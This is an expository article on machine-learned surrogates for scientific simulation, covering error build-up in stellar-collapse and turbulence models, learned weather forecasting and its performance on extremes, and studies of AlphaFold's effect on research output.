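Thümmler and Kuroda studied these problems in a complete simulation, using the stellar-collapse code described earlier. The simulation follows the core of a star of 9.6 solar masses for 53,203 steps, until the core reaches the density of an atomic nucleus and rebounds. They replaced the routine that calculates how neutrinos and matter exchange energy in each grid cell. That routine took 16.9 percent of the run time, so replacing it could speed up the simulation by a factor of at most about 1.2.

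The routine otherwise looked ideal for a network because each answer depends only on the current state of one cell, and the solver supplied 2.74 million training examples. The network crashed the running simulation within two steps, even though it explained 98 percent of the variation in the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) on held-out data.

The immediate cause was error in the predicted energy of the matter, which barely changes in a step. In 59 percent of updates the true change was exactly zero, and the network's error was about 5,500 times the typical change. A 5 percent error in the energy was enough to make the calculated density fall by a factor of 100. Thümmler and Kuroda fixed this by having the network predict the electron fraction and entropy, then computing the energy from them with the solver's formulas. The simulation then lasted 102 steps.

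The remaining errors were small but biased in one direction, and they pushed the simulation into states that no real star reaches. Its entropy rose to 62, while the highest value in the solver's data was 7.8. These states were 73 times as far from their nearest real neighbours as real states are from each other. The network had no training examples there, so its errors grew and pushed the simulation further from real states.

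Error on held-out data did not predict how many steps a network would last. The 14 networks were of two kinds. Those trained on a few dense cells had large errors on the common test and typically lasted about 75 steps, while those trained on cells from the whole star had small errors and lasted about 21. This difference produced a rank correlation of +0.73 between error and steps lasted, but once Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for the kind of network, the correlation was −0.04. Fourteen networks are too few to rule out a modest link, but two versions of one network whose errors differed by 3 percent lasted 56 and 397 steps.

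A single survival time is also unreliable. The best combination of remedies lasted 2,625 steps in its first run, but five retrained copies lasted between 666 and 1,862. Small rounding differences also affected survival. Two implementations of the same network agreed to about 15 decimal places on each call, but one ran past 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293.

### Why the safeguard saved no time

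The standard safeguard is an out-of-distribution gate, a test of whether an input resembles the training data. Thümmler and Kuroda's gate measured how far each cell's state lay from the training examples and sent distant cells to the exact solver. If the gate takes a fraction g of the solver's time, the network takes a fraction r, and the gate sends a fraction d of cells to the solver, the average time per cell relative to the solver is

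g + d + (1 − d)·r

The gate saves time only if the fraction of cells it sends to the solver, d, is less than (1 − g − r)/(1 − r). With g = 0.39 and r = 0.17, the gate had to send fewer than 53 percent of cells to the solver.

In practice, the gate sent between 96.8 and 99.7 percent of cells to the solver. The routine then took 136 percent of its original time, and the whole code ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times its original speed. A simpler gate with g = 0.016 would break even if it sent 98 percent of cells to the solver, which is still about the actual share. A better network hardly reduced that share, which was 98.1 percent with a network that lasted four times as long as another and 99.7 percent with the other.

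The gate correctly sent nearly every cell to the solver, because nearly every cell had left the training distribution. But it was much better at detecting large errors than the small ones that accumulate. In one run it sent 99.88 percent of cells to the solver, and the simulation ran for 6,000 steps without crashing. Its central density still ended 19.9 percent lower than in a run that used only the solver.

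That error averages about 0.003 percent per step. The accumulated error barely grew for about 600 steps, then rose almost linearly, as it does when the bias is steady. To keep it within 1 percent over all 53,203 steps, the bias would have to be about 200 times smaller.

These runs used one code and simulated one star, though the network showed a similar bias on data from six other stars. Thümmler and Kuroda think a faster exact solver is the better route. They cite a group that reorganised the same calculation for graphics processors and made it up to 100 times as fast as on one ordinary processor core.

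A gate that chooses between a network's prediction and an exact calculation can save work in better conditions. Kang and colleagues tested one on a molecular simulation, where quantum calculations take most of the time. It used exact calculations for 75 structures and accepted the network's forces for the other 227, with no error above the set limit. Because about a quarter of the structures still needed exact calculations, the speedup can't exceed about four times, and stricter limits brought the method closer to calculating every structure exactly. The test also replayed a fixed trajectory, so the network's errors could not move the atoms into unfamiliar structures.

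### Training a network to recover

Several remedies also train the network on imperfect inputs. Dai and colleagues compared five on the same turbulent flow, starting from the same basic network.

| Training method | What it does | Steps before the energy left its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| One step only | Learns from correct states | 21 |
| Pushforward | Learns from its own slightly wrong output | 24 |
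| Noise | Adds random errors to the inputs | 29 |
| Unrolled training | Adjusts the network over four linked steps | 89 |
| Denoising refinement | Cleans up each predicted state, including fine detail | 110 |
| Relabelled states | Learns the solver's answer for states where the network is likely to fail | 721 |

Noise helps much more on some problems. *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports that a moderate amount cut the long-run error for a bending beam from 0.190 to 0.040. The error was 0.199 with ten times as much noise and 0.286 with a tenth as much. The best setting raised the one-step error by about half.

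When a network is trained on turbulence with noise added to its inputs, the training target is still the future of the undisturbed flow, as if the flow erased the disturbance. Viscosity does erase small-scale noise, but a network's own errors are mostly large-scale, and a real flow carries those forward. Dai and colleagues therefore ran the solver from 242 disturbed states and trained the network on the flows that resulted.

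Refinement addresses a different weakness, the basic network's poor accuracy on small eddies. These eddies hold little of the energy, so training that minimises the average squared error gives them almost no weight. Near the smallest scales, the basic network's error was about three times the size of the signal.

The 721 steps are 36 turnover times, well past the point where anyone could predict the exact flow. The statistics were still off, with a measure of small-scale swirling 7.4 times too high over the first 200 steps. The same method extended another type of network's run only from 17 steps to 35. The tests also used mild turbulence on one grid size.

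Thümmler and Kuroda tried a similar remedy for the collapsing star, adding states the network had visited to its training data and labelling them with the solver. Before the core's rebound, this extended survival from 102 steps to 557. After the rebound, it made all five networks worse, and average survival fell from 64 steps to 6.

### Keeping the equations

Hybrid models keep the solver and use a network for one part of it. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, replaced the formulas for cloud droplets, ice and rain in the climate model ICON with a network. Without a rule against negative amounts of water, the simulation crashed within days. With that rule and a second that kept changes within the range seen in training, it ran for ten simulated years. The two rules typically acted on fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points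 at any step.

Networks with similar test scores lasted for very different lengths of time. A network that explained 67 percent of the variation in the test data lasted 5 days, one at 68 percent lasted two months, and one at 74 percent lasted at least ten years. Sarauer and colleagues conclude that a good test score is not enough. But ranking their networks by score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how long they lasted, which was not true for the collapsing star. The solver may explain the difference, because it keeps the rest of the atmosphere close to states the network was trained on.

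Other work on climate models is also mixed on whether lowering a network's test error improves the running model. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, tested 2,970 networks and found that some changes that lowered the test error made the running model more likely to crash. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) describes a later public competition that asked entrants only to lower the test error. Some of the resulting designs did improve the running model.

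A stable model does not necessarily simulate the climate better. Sarauer and colleagues' model produced an average cloud cover of 68.5 percent, compared with 63.5 percent in observations and 64.4 percent with the old formulas. It was trained on 12 days in January and matched July observations less well than the old formulas did.

Another hybrid alternates K network steps with M solver steps, so the solver can restore the fine detail. Even if the network took no time, the speedup could not exceed (K + M)/M. In the collapsing-star simulation, one exact step for every 50 network steps did not delay the crash. Thümmler and Kuroda estimate that they would need one about every three steps, which would eliminate the speedup.

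### Exact corrections

Some errors can be removed exactly when researchers want averages. Suppose a learned sampler draws a structure x with a known probability q(x), and U(x) is its energy. Giving each sample the weight

w(x) = exp(−U(x)/kT) / q(x)

corrects the averages, provided the sampler can produce every relevant structure. *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* (2026) measures how well this works by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / (B·Σw²) for B samples. It is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if a few samples carry nearly all the weight.

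Large systems are difficult because the small mismatches for each particle add up. *Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (2025) reports an effective sample size of 82.7 percent for ice with 64 simplified water molecules and 0.02 percent with 1,728. *Boltzmann Generators for Condensed Matter via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) reports more than 3 percent at 1,000 molecules. Proteins are harder, and *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* found low effective sample sizes for every known method on anything larger than alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule.

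An accept-reject step has the same purpose. The sampler proposes a structure x′ to replace the current x, and the program accepts it with probability

min{1, [p(x′)·q(x)] / [p(x)·q(x′)]}

where p(x) = exp(−U(x)/kT). If the sampler draws some structure too often, its q is large and the program rejects it more often. *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (2026) uses this step to remove the remaining bias of a learned sampler. The correction requires exact energy calculations for every proposal. *Nuclear Quantum Effects as a Denoising Problem* (2026) gives the formula but reports its results without using it.

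### Which tasks are exposed

AlphaFold predicts each structure separately, so an error in one can't affect another, and it reuses its own output for only four passes. BioEmu's independent samples can all share the same bias, but the bias doesn't grow with the number of samples. BioEmu2 feeds each structure back in when it simulates motion, so errors can build up over its long trajectories, but not across its independent samples.

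Researchers can also avoid feeding a model its own output by having it predict the state at a distant time directly, as *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) proposes. This helps if the system is predictable that far ahead. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting states can lead to very different futures, and a network trained to minimise squared error predicts their average, which is too smooth.

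Accumulated errors can affect a task's result if the model takes its own output as input, nothing outside the model corrects the state, and the result depends on where the state ends up. The severity depends on the number of steps or, in a chaotic system, the number of Lyapunov times. Duraisamy estimates that errors in a ten-day weather forecast double about three to five times, and each new forecast starts from fresh observations. In a rotating detonation engine, a type of rocket engine, a few milliseconds of operation cover 10,000 to 100,000 Lyapunov times.

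| Task | Does the output return as input? | What limits the error | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | Only for four passes | Training on the final answer | Very low |
| Screening crystals or drug molecules | No | Each case is separate | None |
| Designing gravitational-wave detectors | Yes, during the search | The simulator checks the designs | Low |
| Ten-day weather forecast | Yes | A short horizon and new observations | Moderate |
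| Learned clouds in a climate model | Yes, for years | The other equations and limits on water | High |
| MD with a learned force field | Yes, for millions of steps or more | Energy conservation, if built in | High if atoms reach unfamiliar structures |
| Neutrino routine in a collapsing star | Yes, for 53,203 steps | Almost nothing without the solver | Very high |

MD is a special case because researchers rarely need the exact path. If the forces come from an energy function, a slightly wrong model still settles into a stable distribution of structures. That distribution is wrong by a fixed amount, so a longer run doesn't make the averages worse. But a longer run does make it more likely that the simulation will collapse, as Fu and colleagues saw.

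## Weather forecasting: learned models in daily use

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of a learned model doing the job of a full simulation in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has issued forecasts from a learned model since February 2025. This model is more accurate than ECMWF's physical model for most quantities and uses far less energy, but it starts each forecast from data that the physical model helps produce.

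### Minutes or hours per step

A physical forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and ships don't cover every grid cell. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre combines these observations with a short forecast from the previous run. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result an analysis.

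ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves the equations for air motion, heat and moisture a few minutes at a time, on a grid with cells about 9 kilometres wide. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If a storm appears in 10 of 50 forecasts, its estimated probability is 20 percent.

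A learned model starts from the same kind of analysis but moves ahead 6 or 12 hours per step, taking its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, compared with 1,440 for a solver with ten-minute steps. The solver needs short steps because its equations describe how the atmosphere changes from moment to moment, and a step of several hours would make the solution inaccurate or unstable. The learned model can take long steps because it learned from examples how the atmosphere changes over six hours.

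### In service since 2025

ECMWF put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble of 51 learned forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). The US weather agency, NOAA, put its learned global models into operation in December 2025.

ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than those of its physical model, the IFS, for most surface and upper-air variables up to 15 days ahead, according to *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, AIFS gains up to a day of lead time, so its four-day forecast can be about as good as the IFS's three-day forecast. The IFS is a strong baseline, and its forecasts improved more in 2025 than in any other year for over a decade.

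A learned forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physical one. Some of that saving comes from a coarser grid, because AIFS cells are about 31 kilometres wide. Computation rises about eightfold each time the grid spacing halves, so an IFS run at 31 kilometres would need roughly a fortieth of what it uses now, and the saving might be nearer 25-fold. But a coarser IFS would also be less accurate, and the fair comparison is at equal accuracy, so the thousandfold figure is reasonable for large-scale weather. It doesn't apply to fine local detail, for which ECMWF still relies on the IFS.

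Learned models reduce waiting time by less than they reduce total computation. ECMWF says its learned ensemble runs over 10 times faster than its physical one. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 for learned models in general. The figures probably differ because a physical model spreads its work over many processors, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

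By late 2026 ECMWF was extending learned models beyond ordinary weather forecasts. In October it began experimental ten-day forecasts of dust, other aerosols and reactive gases (ECMWF, 2026). *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (ECMWF, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts waves, sea ice and the surface ocean together with the atmosphere.

On 4 December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model takes 24-hour steps to limit error build-up, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of the 168 needed with six-hour steps. It is as skilful as the IFS ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with much smaller systematic errors. Its forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels slowly eastward, also stay useful about eight days longer than those of the IFS.

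### What the physical model still supplies

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made by running one version of its forecasting and assimilation system over decades of past observations. ERA5 provides a complete record of the global atmosphere, including places where nobody was measuring. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most learned models depend on ERA5 or the IFS's operational analyses for both training and forecasting.

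A model trained on ERA5 can beat the IFS partly because observations have already corrected the states it learns to predict six hours ahead. It therefore doesn't simply copy the IFS's forecast errors, as a plain surrogate would.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) argues that if physical modelling deteriorated, so would the training data, starting states and benchmarks that learned models rely on. The thousandfold energy saving covers only the forecast. ECMWF has to run data assimilation first, so its end-to-end saving is smaller.

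Forecasting directly from observations would remove both dependencies. ECMWF's version, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), trains only on observations and uses no reanalysis or analysis. To start a forecast, it steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows. It produced skilful forecasts in experiments on past cases. In November 2026, ECMWF described a prototype that runs every day on live data, at grid spacings of about 100 and 30 kilometres.

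Live data are harder to use than a prepared archive because observations arrive late, with gaps and faults, and the set of available instruments changes. The prototype also uses only some of the available types of observation. Its advantage is that it can produce a forecast within minutes of receiving the newest observations, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to hourly updates.

### Forecasting the average of possible futures

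The first successful learned models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, issue a single forecast. Their developers usually trained them to minimise the squared error, which leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a city is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, the forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 39 °C. That temperature won't occur, and someone reading the forecast couldn't tell that the city might break its record of 40 °C.

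Averaging also blurs the map. If a storm could be in either of two places, the average shows a weak storm in both. A single run of a physical model shows one storm at full strength, though possibly in the wrong place.

Ensemble models mostly avoid this problem. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that generates a different possible future each time it runs. Other ensembles, including Google's WeatherNext 2, are trained on a score that rewards the right range of outcomes, so predicting only the average does not give the best score.

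### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether learned models can predict weather outside the range of their local training data. They took the highest and lowest ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month, then looked for later values that broke these records. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each cell and time separately.

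For ordinary weather, most of the learned models beat ECMWF's single high-resolution IFS forecast (HRES). For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time. The learned models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

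Three studies in October 2026 challenged that conclusion. One of them, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shares its second author with the original test. It compared HRES with three learned models, including Microsoft's Aurora, on the same cases from 2022 and counted each kind of error. The table shows the results for heat records.

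| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records partly because it forecast too many. Tests limited to cases in which a record fell don't penalize false alarms, and HRES does better on them. The learned models do better at longer lead times under a score that can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues found that, after correcting each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records, all the models held roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen the problem with false alarms and also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded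 the record. HRES still did better in those cases.

The choice between HRES and a learned model therefore depends on what the forecast is for. A city that opens cooling centres may prefer false alarms to missed heatwaves and so choose HRES, but Biegert and colleagues' results suggest that correcting a learned model could give a similar benefit.

### Ensembles on the same records

National weather services mostly rely on ensembles, so a comparison of ensembles is closer to how forecasters work. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which for a forecast probability p is the average of

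(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, the score was 24 percent better than that of the IFS ensemble for WeatherNext 2 and 21 percent better for GenCast.

Between 39 and 45 percent of the observed records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, depending on the lead time. The figure was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. In the July 2022 heatwave in London, the observed temperature was higher than every IFS member predicted even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave it a substantial probability. A simple statistical correction of the IFS reduced the share of records hotter than every member to 9 to 16 percent, but improved its Brier score by only 14 percent.

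The results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analyses, which were also used to fine-tune the learned models. In 2022 those analyses contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the two learned models did better than the IFS at some times of day and worse at others. Weather stations are a more independent check. At 5,778 of them, the learned models again did better than the IFS, but by a smaller margin. There, 50 to 52 percent of records were above every ensemble member for the learned models, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS.

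*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested how far beyond a record the skill of four learned ensembles extends, using ERA5 as the truth on a coarse grid over land in 2022. Two days ahead, they scored 18 to 34 percent better than the IFS ensemble for record-breaking heat. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage was 55 to 62 percent.

That larger figure is weak evidence about the most extreme heat itself, since only 28 cases went so far beyond the record. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the IFS ensemble overestimated the probability of such heat by a factor of about eight. For cold, the learned ensembles also did better on the extremes that occurred. For wind, the results were mixed, and one of the four was worse than the IFS throughout.

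Van Velthoven and colleagues offer another explanation for the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found. Among the cases that turned out hottest, even a perfect forecast of the average will be too cool, and the hotter the cases, the larger the error. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the models can't extrapolate. Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic models would have similar limits. The evidence on heat and cold now goes against that suspicion, though it covers only 2022.

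### Storms stronger than any in the training data

When weather breaks a local record, the training data of a global model may still include similar weather from elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, which *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) attributes to similar storms elsewhere in the training data.

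Sun and colleagues tested this by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned model developed at Nvidia. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the threshold for a Category 3 storm. For another version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

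All versions forecast ordinary weather and cyclone tracks about equally well, but the version trained without strong storms couldn't forecast a Category 5. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts by each version trained on strong storms showed the pressure falling to 970 hectopascals, the level of a Category 5 in ERA5. Every forecast by the version trained without them kept it above 980 over five days and predicted that the storm would weaken at first, with nothing to warn a forecaster of the error.

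Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin did much less harm, because the model had learned enough from the other basin to forecast strengthening, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. Strong winter storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because temperature contrasts drive them, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. The experiment covers only one model, now old, but it shows that average scores can hide a complete failure on rare events.

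Newer learned models forecast a cyclone's location better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. On 41 storms from 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than the IFS ensemble for about 90 percent of them, and GenCast did so for 78 percent. Both underestimated the strongest winds, while the IFS stayed within 10 percent of the reference. ECMWF reports the same pattern for AIFS.

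One likely cause of the bias is the training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates cyclones' peak winds. Further training on sharper operational analyses didn't remove the bias. Tracks are easier to forecast because they depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Chalumeau and colleagues' models had seen strong cyclones in training, so the study doesn't repeat Sun and colleagues' test.

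Hybrids can combine the strengths of learned and physical models. The 2026 review of extreme weather describes forecasts of the July 2023 floods in North China in which a detailed regional physical model took the conditions at its edges from the learned model Pangu-Weather instead of a global physical model. This extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

### Why climate is harder

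After about two weeks, most of the information about the atmosphere's starting state is lost. A climate projection depends instead on how the atmosphere, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases and other pollutants over decades. Learned models train on a record with only one history of emissions, and much of a projection concerns conditions outside that record.

Errors also have longer to build up in a climate projection. A century takes about 146,000 six-hour steps, with no new observations to correct the model along the way, and nobody can check the projection for decades. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* adds that a climate model must be accurate for emissions scenarios that never happened, because policymakers want to compare alternatives.

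Early learned weather models did poorly on this kind of question. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) forecast a 2017 California storm from the starting conditions of a warmer climate and compared the results with those of a physical model. Two of the learned models, AFNO and SFNO, lost almost all of the added warming signal within 24 hours. Sun and colleagues cite later work in which learned models kept fairly robust short-range skill in a changed climate, but that is weak evidence of how well they would predict a response that takes decades.

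Researchers have since built models specifically for climate, called emulators. Some step the atmosphere forward as a weather model does. Others predict temperature or sea level from an emissions scenario in seconds, while a full climate model can take months on a supercomputer to simulate one scenario. Developers usually train this second type on the full model's results for six to eight realistic scenarios.

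An MIT group found in November 2026 that emulators trained this way can fail on unfamiliar scenarios, such as one that cut a local pollutant while other emissions kept rising (WebWire, *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction*). The group wrote an algorithm that designs an artificial training scenario with rapid swings in emissions. No country would produce such swings, but they contain more information about how the climate responds. An emulator trained on this scenario handled the unfamiliar ones and needed only one run of the full model. The computing used to produce the training data could therefore break even after about one scenario instead of six to eight. Like any surrogate, the emulator still copies the full model's errors, including any mistake in how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

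### What made weather favourable

Weather services had been collecting suitable data for decades before anyone trained a network on them. ECMWF's ERA5 archive, sampled four times a day from 1979 to 2017, gives about 57,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere in one format. ECMWF had made the archive for other purposes, so developers didn't have to pay for the observations or the physical simulation used to produce it.

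Every forecast can also be checked against the actual weather within days, so a persistent error shows up quickly. Developers can't easily make a learned model look good by choosing a weak baseline, because the physical forecasts are public and among the best available. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare ensembles from the world's forecasting centres for two decades.

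Few other simulations run as often as weather forecasts. If ECMWF runs 51 learned forecasts four times a day, it produces about 74,000 a year. At 15 days per forecast, that is about 4.5 million six-hour steps. Spread over that many forecasts, the computation used for training adds little to each one.

Weather models also have the advantage of forecasting the same system every day. The mountains and oceans are the same as in the training data, and most of the weather is similar, whereas a protein model has to handle molecules that were not in its training data. This advantage shrinks as the climate warms and more weather breaks records. The archive's quality is also uneven. ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, so Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their tests of extremes.

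## Whether faster calculation has produced more science

A predicted protein structure helps only if biologists learn something from it, whereas a better weather forecast is useful as soon as a weather service issues it. Several groups have recently tried to measure whether biologists do learn from predicted structures. This is hard because Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and the first 365,000 predicted structures to everyone at once, in July 2021. With no group of biologists left without access, each study had to construct its own comparison, and the results differ a good deal.

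### Users against non-users

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose papers built on AlphaFold 2 with structural biologists whose papers did not. They counted a paper as building on AlphaFold 2 if it cited AlphaFold 2 directly or through a chain of other papers. They matched the two groups on publication history, discipline, location and COVID-19 research, then compared how each group's output changed.

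AlphaFold 2 users submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank than the comparison group. But individual users published only 2.5 percent more papers, and laboratories 5.1 percent more. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2 as an ordinary structural biology paper, though users' work as a whole did not gain clinical citations. Patents were 22.6 percent more likely to cite individual users and 34.2 percent more likely to cite laboratories. Other recent advances in structural biology, including some without AI, had similar effects on papers and patents.

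Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that users may have been better funded or more innovative to begin with, which matching can't rule out. Citations also overstate use, since a paper can cite AlphaFold without depending on it. Some counts are also uncertain. Their summary lists 607 patents that cite work building directly on AlphaFold 2, but their full report lists 100. Google DeepMind supported the study, though Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says on its *AI in Science* page that it kept full control of the method and the report.

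In a CESifo working paper, Zhengyi Yu compared all structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, to avoid bias from who chooses to use AlphaFold. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10 percent more citations, and they published 4 percent more in high-impact journals. However, anything else that changed structural biology after 2021 would also look like an effect of AlphaFold in this comparison.

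Studies of AI in general report far larger gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers more than 40 million papers over four decades. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, researchers who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations. The study includes every kind of AI, so it doesn't test AlphaFold. But the tools alone probably can't explain a threefold gap, since matched AlphaFold users gained 2.5 percent and productive researchers are more likely to take up new methods.

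### Proteins with and without a known structure

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins rather than people. Of the roughly 570,000 proteins in SwissProt, an expert-curated database, about 8 percent already had a measured structure before July 2021, so AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about their shape. The rest had no measured structure and gained a predicted one almost at once. If predictions help research, the number of papers on these unsolved proteins should have grown faster than the number on the others.

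Hill and Stein counted papers on proteins, excluding those that report structures. After AlphaFold, papers on proteins with unsolved structures rose 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on solved ones, and by 2024 the gap was 35 to 40 percent. Before AlphaFold, the two groups had grown at similar rates. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold by 2024, which makes AlphaFold the likely cause. These figures are relative, so they don't show how much of the change was extra research and how much was biologists choosing different proteins.

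In one of their examples, the biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, recognizes sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, which led her team to suspect that it joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds Bouncer. The team then confirmed this by experiment. The prediction helped the team choose which experiment to run, a benefit that comparing computing times would not measure.

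Laboratories kept measuring structures at about the same rate as before. More than 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Biologists also want to see a protein under particular conditions, such as with a drug attached. Some may prefer the work they trained for.

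AlphaFold did make one step of these experiments easier. To turn X-ray data into a structure, researchers usually start from a similar structure that is already known, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used this method for just under half of the proteins that had no known relative. After AlphaFold, that share rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure can serve as the starting point.

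But most of the work comes earlier, when the laboratory produces, purifies and crystallizes the protein. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, note that even the Protein Structure Initiative deposited structures for fewer than 3 percent of its chosen proteins. This may be why an easier last step did not raise the total.

Hill and Stein also looked at an early stage of drug discovery, in which laboratories test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase in these tests for unsolved proteins in the three years after AlphaFold. The estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private.

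### Familiar or unfamiliar proteins

Mohnen and Gans found an increase in experiments, while Hill and Stein found a steady total. Mohnen and Gans compared how deposits changed for proteins according to the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein with a confident prediction throughout, deposits rose by 41 percent, and further deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64 percent. Both results can be true if laboratories moved their effort towards well-predicted proteins without doing much more work overall.

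Most of this extra work was on familiar proteins. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Structures showing a protein in a new shape or with another molecule attached became more common, and new folds became rarer. Future models will therefore train on more examples of alternative shapes and bound molecules, which current models handle poorly, but fewer of unfamiliar proteins.

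Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 245,396 structures in the PDB. The share of new structures that came from novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came mainly from papers that cite AlphaFold.

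Differences in definition may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70 percent identical and counted a protein as novel if nobody had deposited a structure from its group. A protein they counted as novel can still be a fairly close relative of a known one. They also compare the field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with each other over the same years. I don't think either study proves that AlphaFold has widened or narrowed the field.

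### The materials study that MIT disowned

The most dramatic evidence on this question came from a paper that MIT later disowned. In November 2024, an MIT doctoral student posted a study of 1,018 scientists at a US company's materials laboratory. According to Slashdot, it reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor added that the paper was already affecting projections of what AI would do for science, so it is worth checking whether forecasts from that period rely on it.

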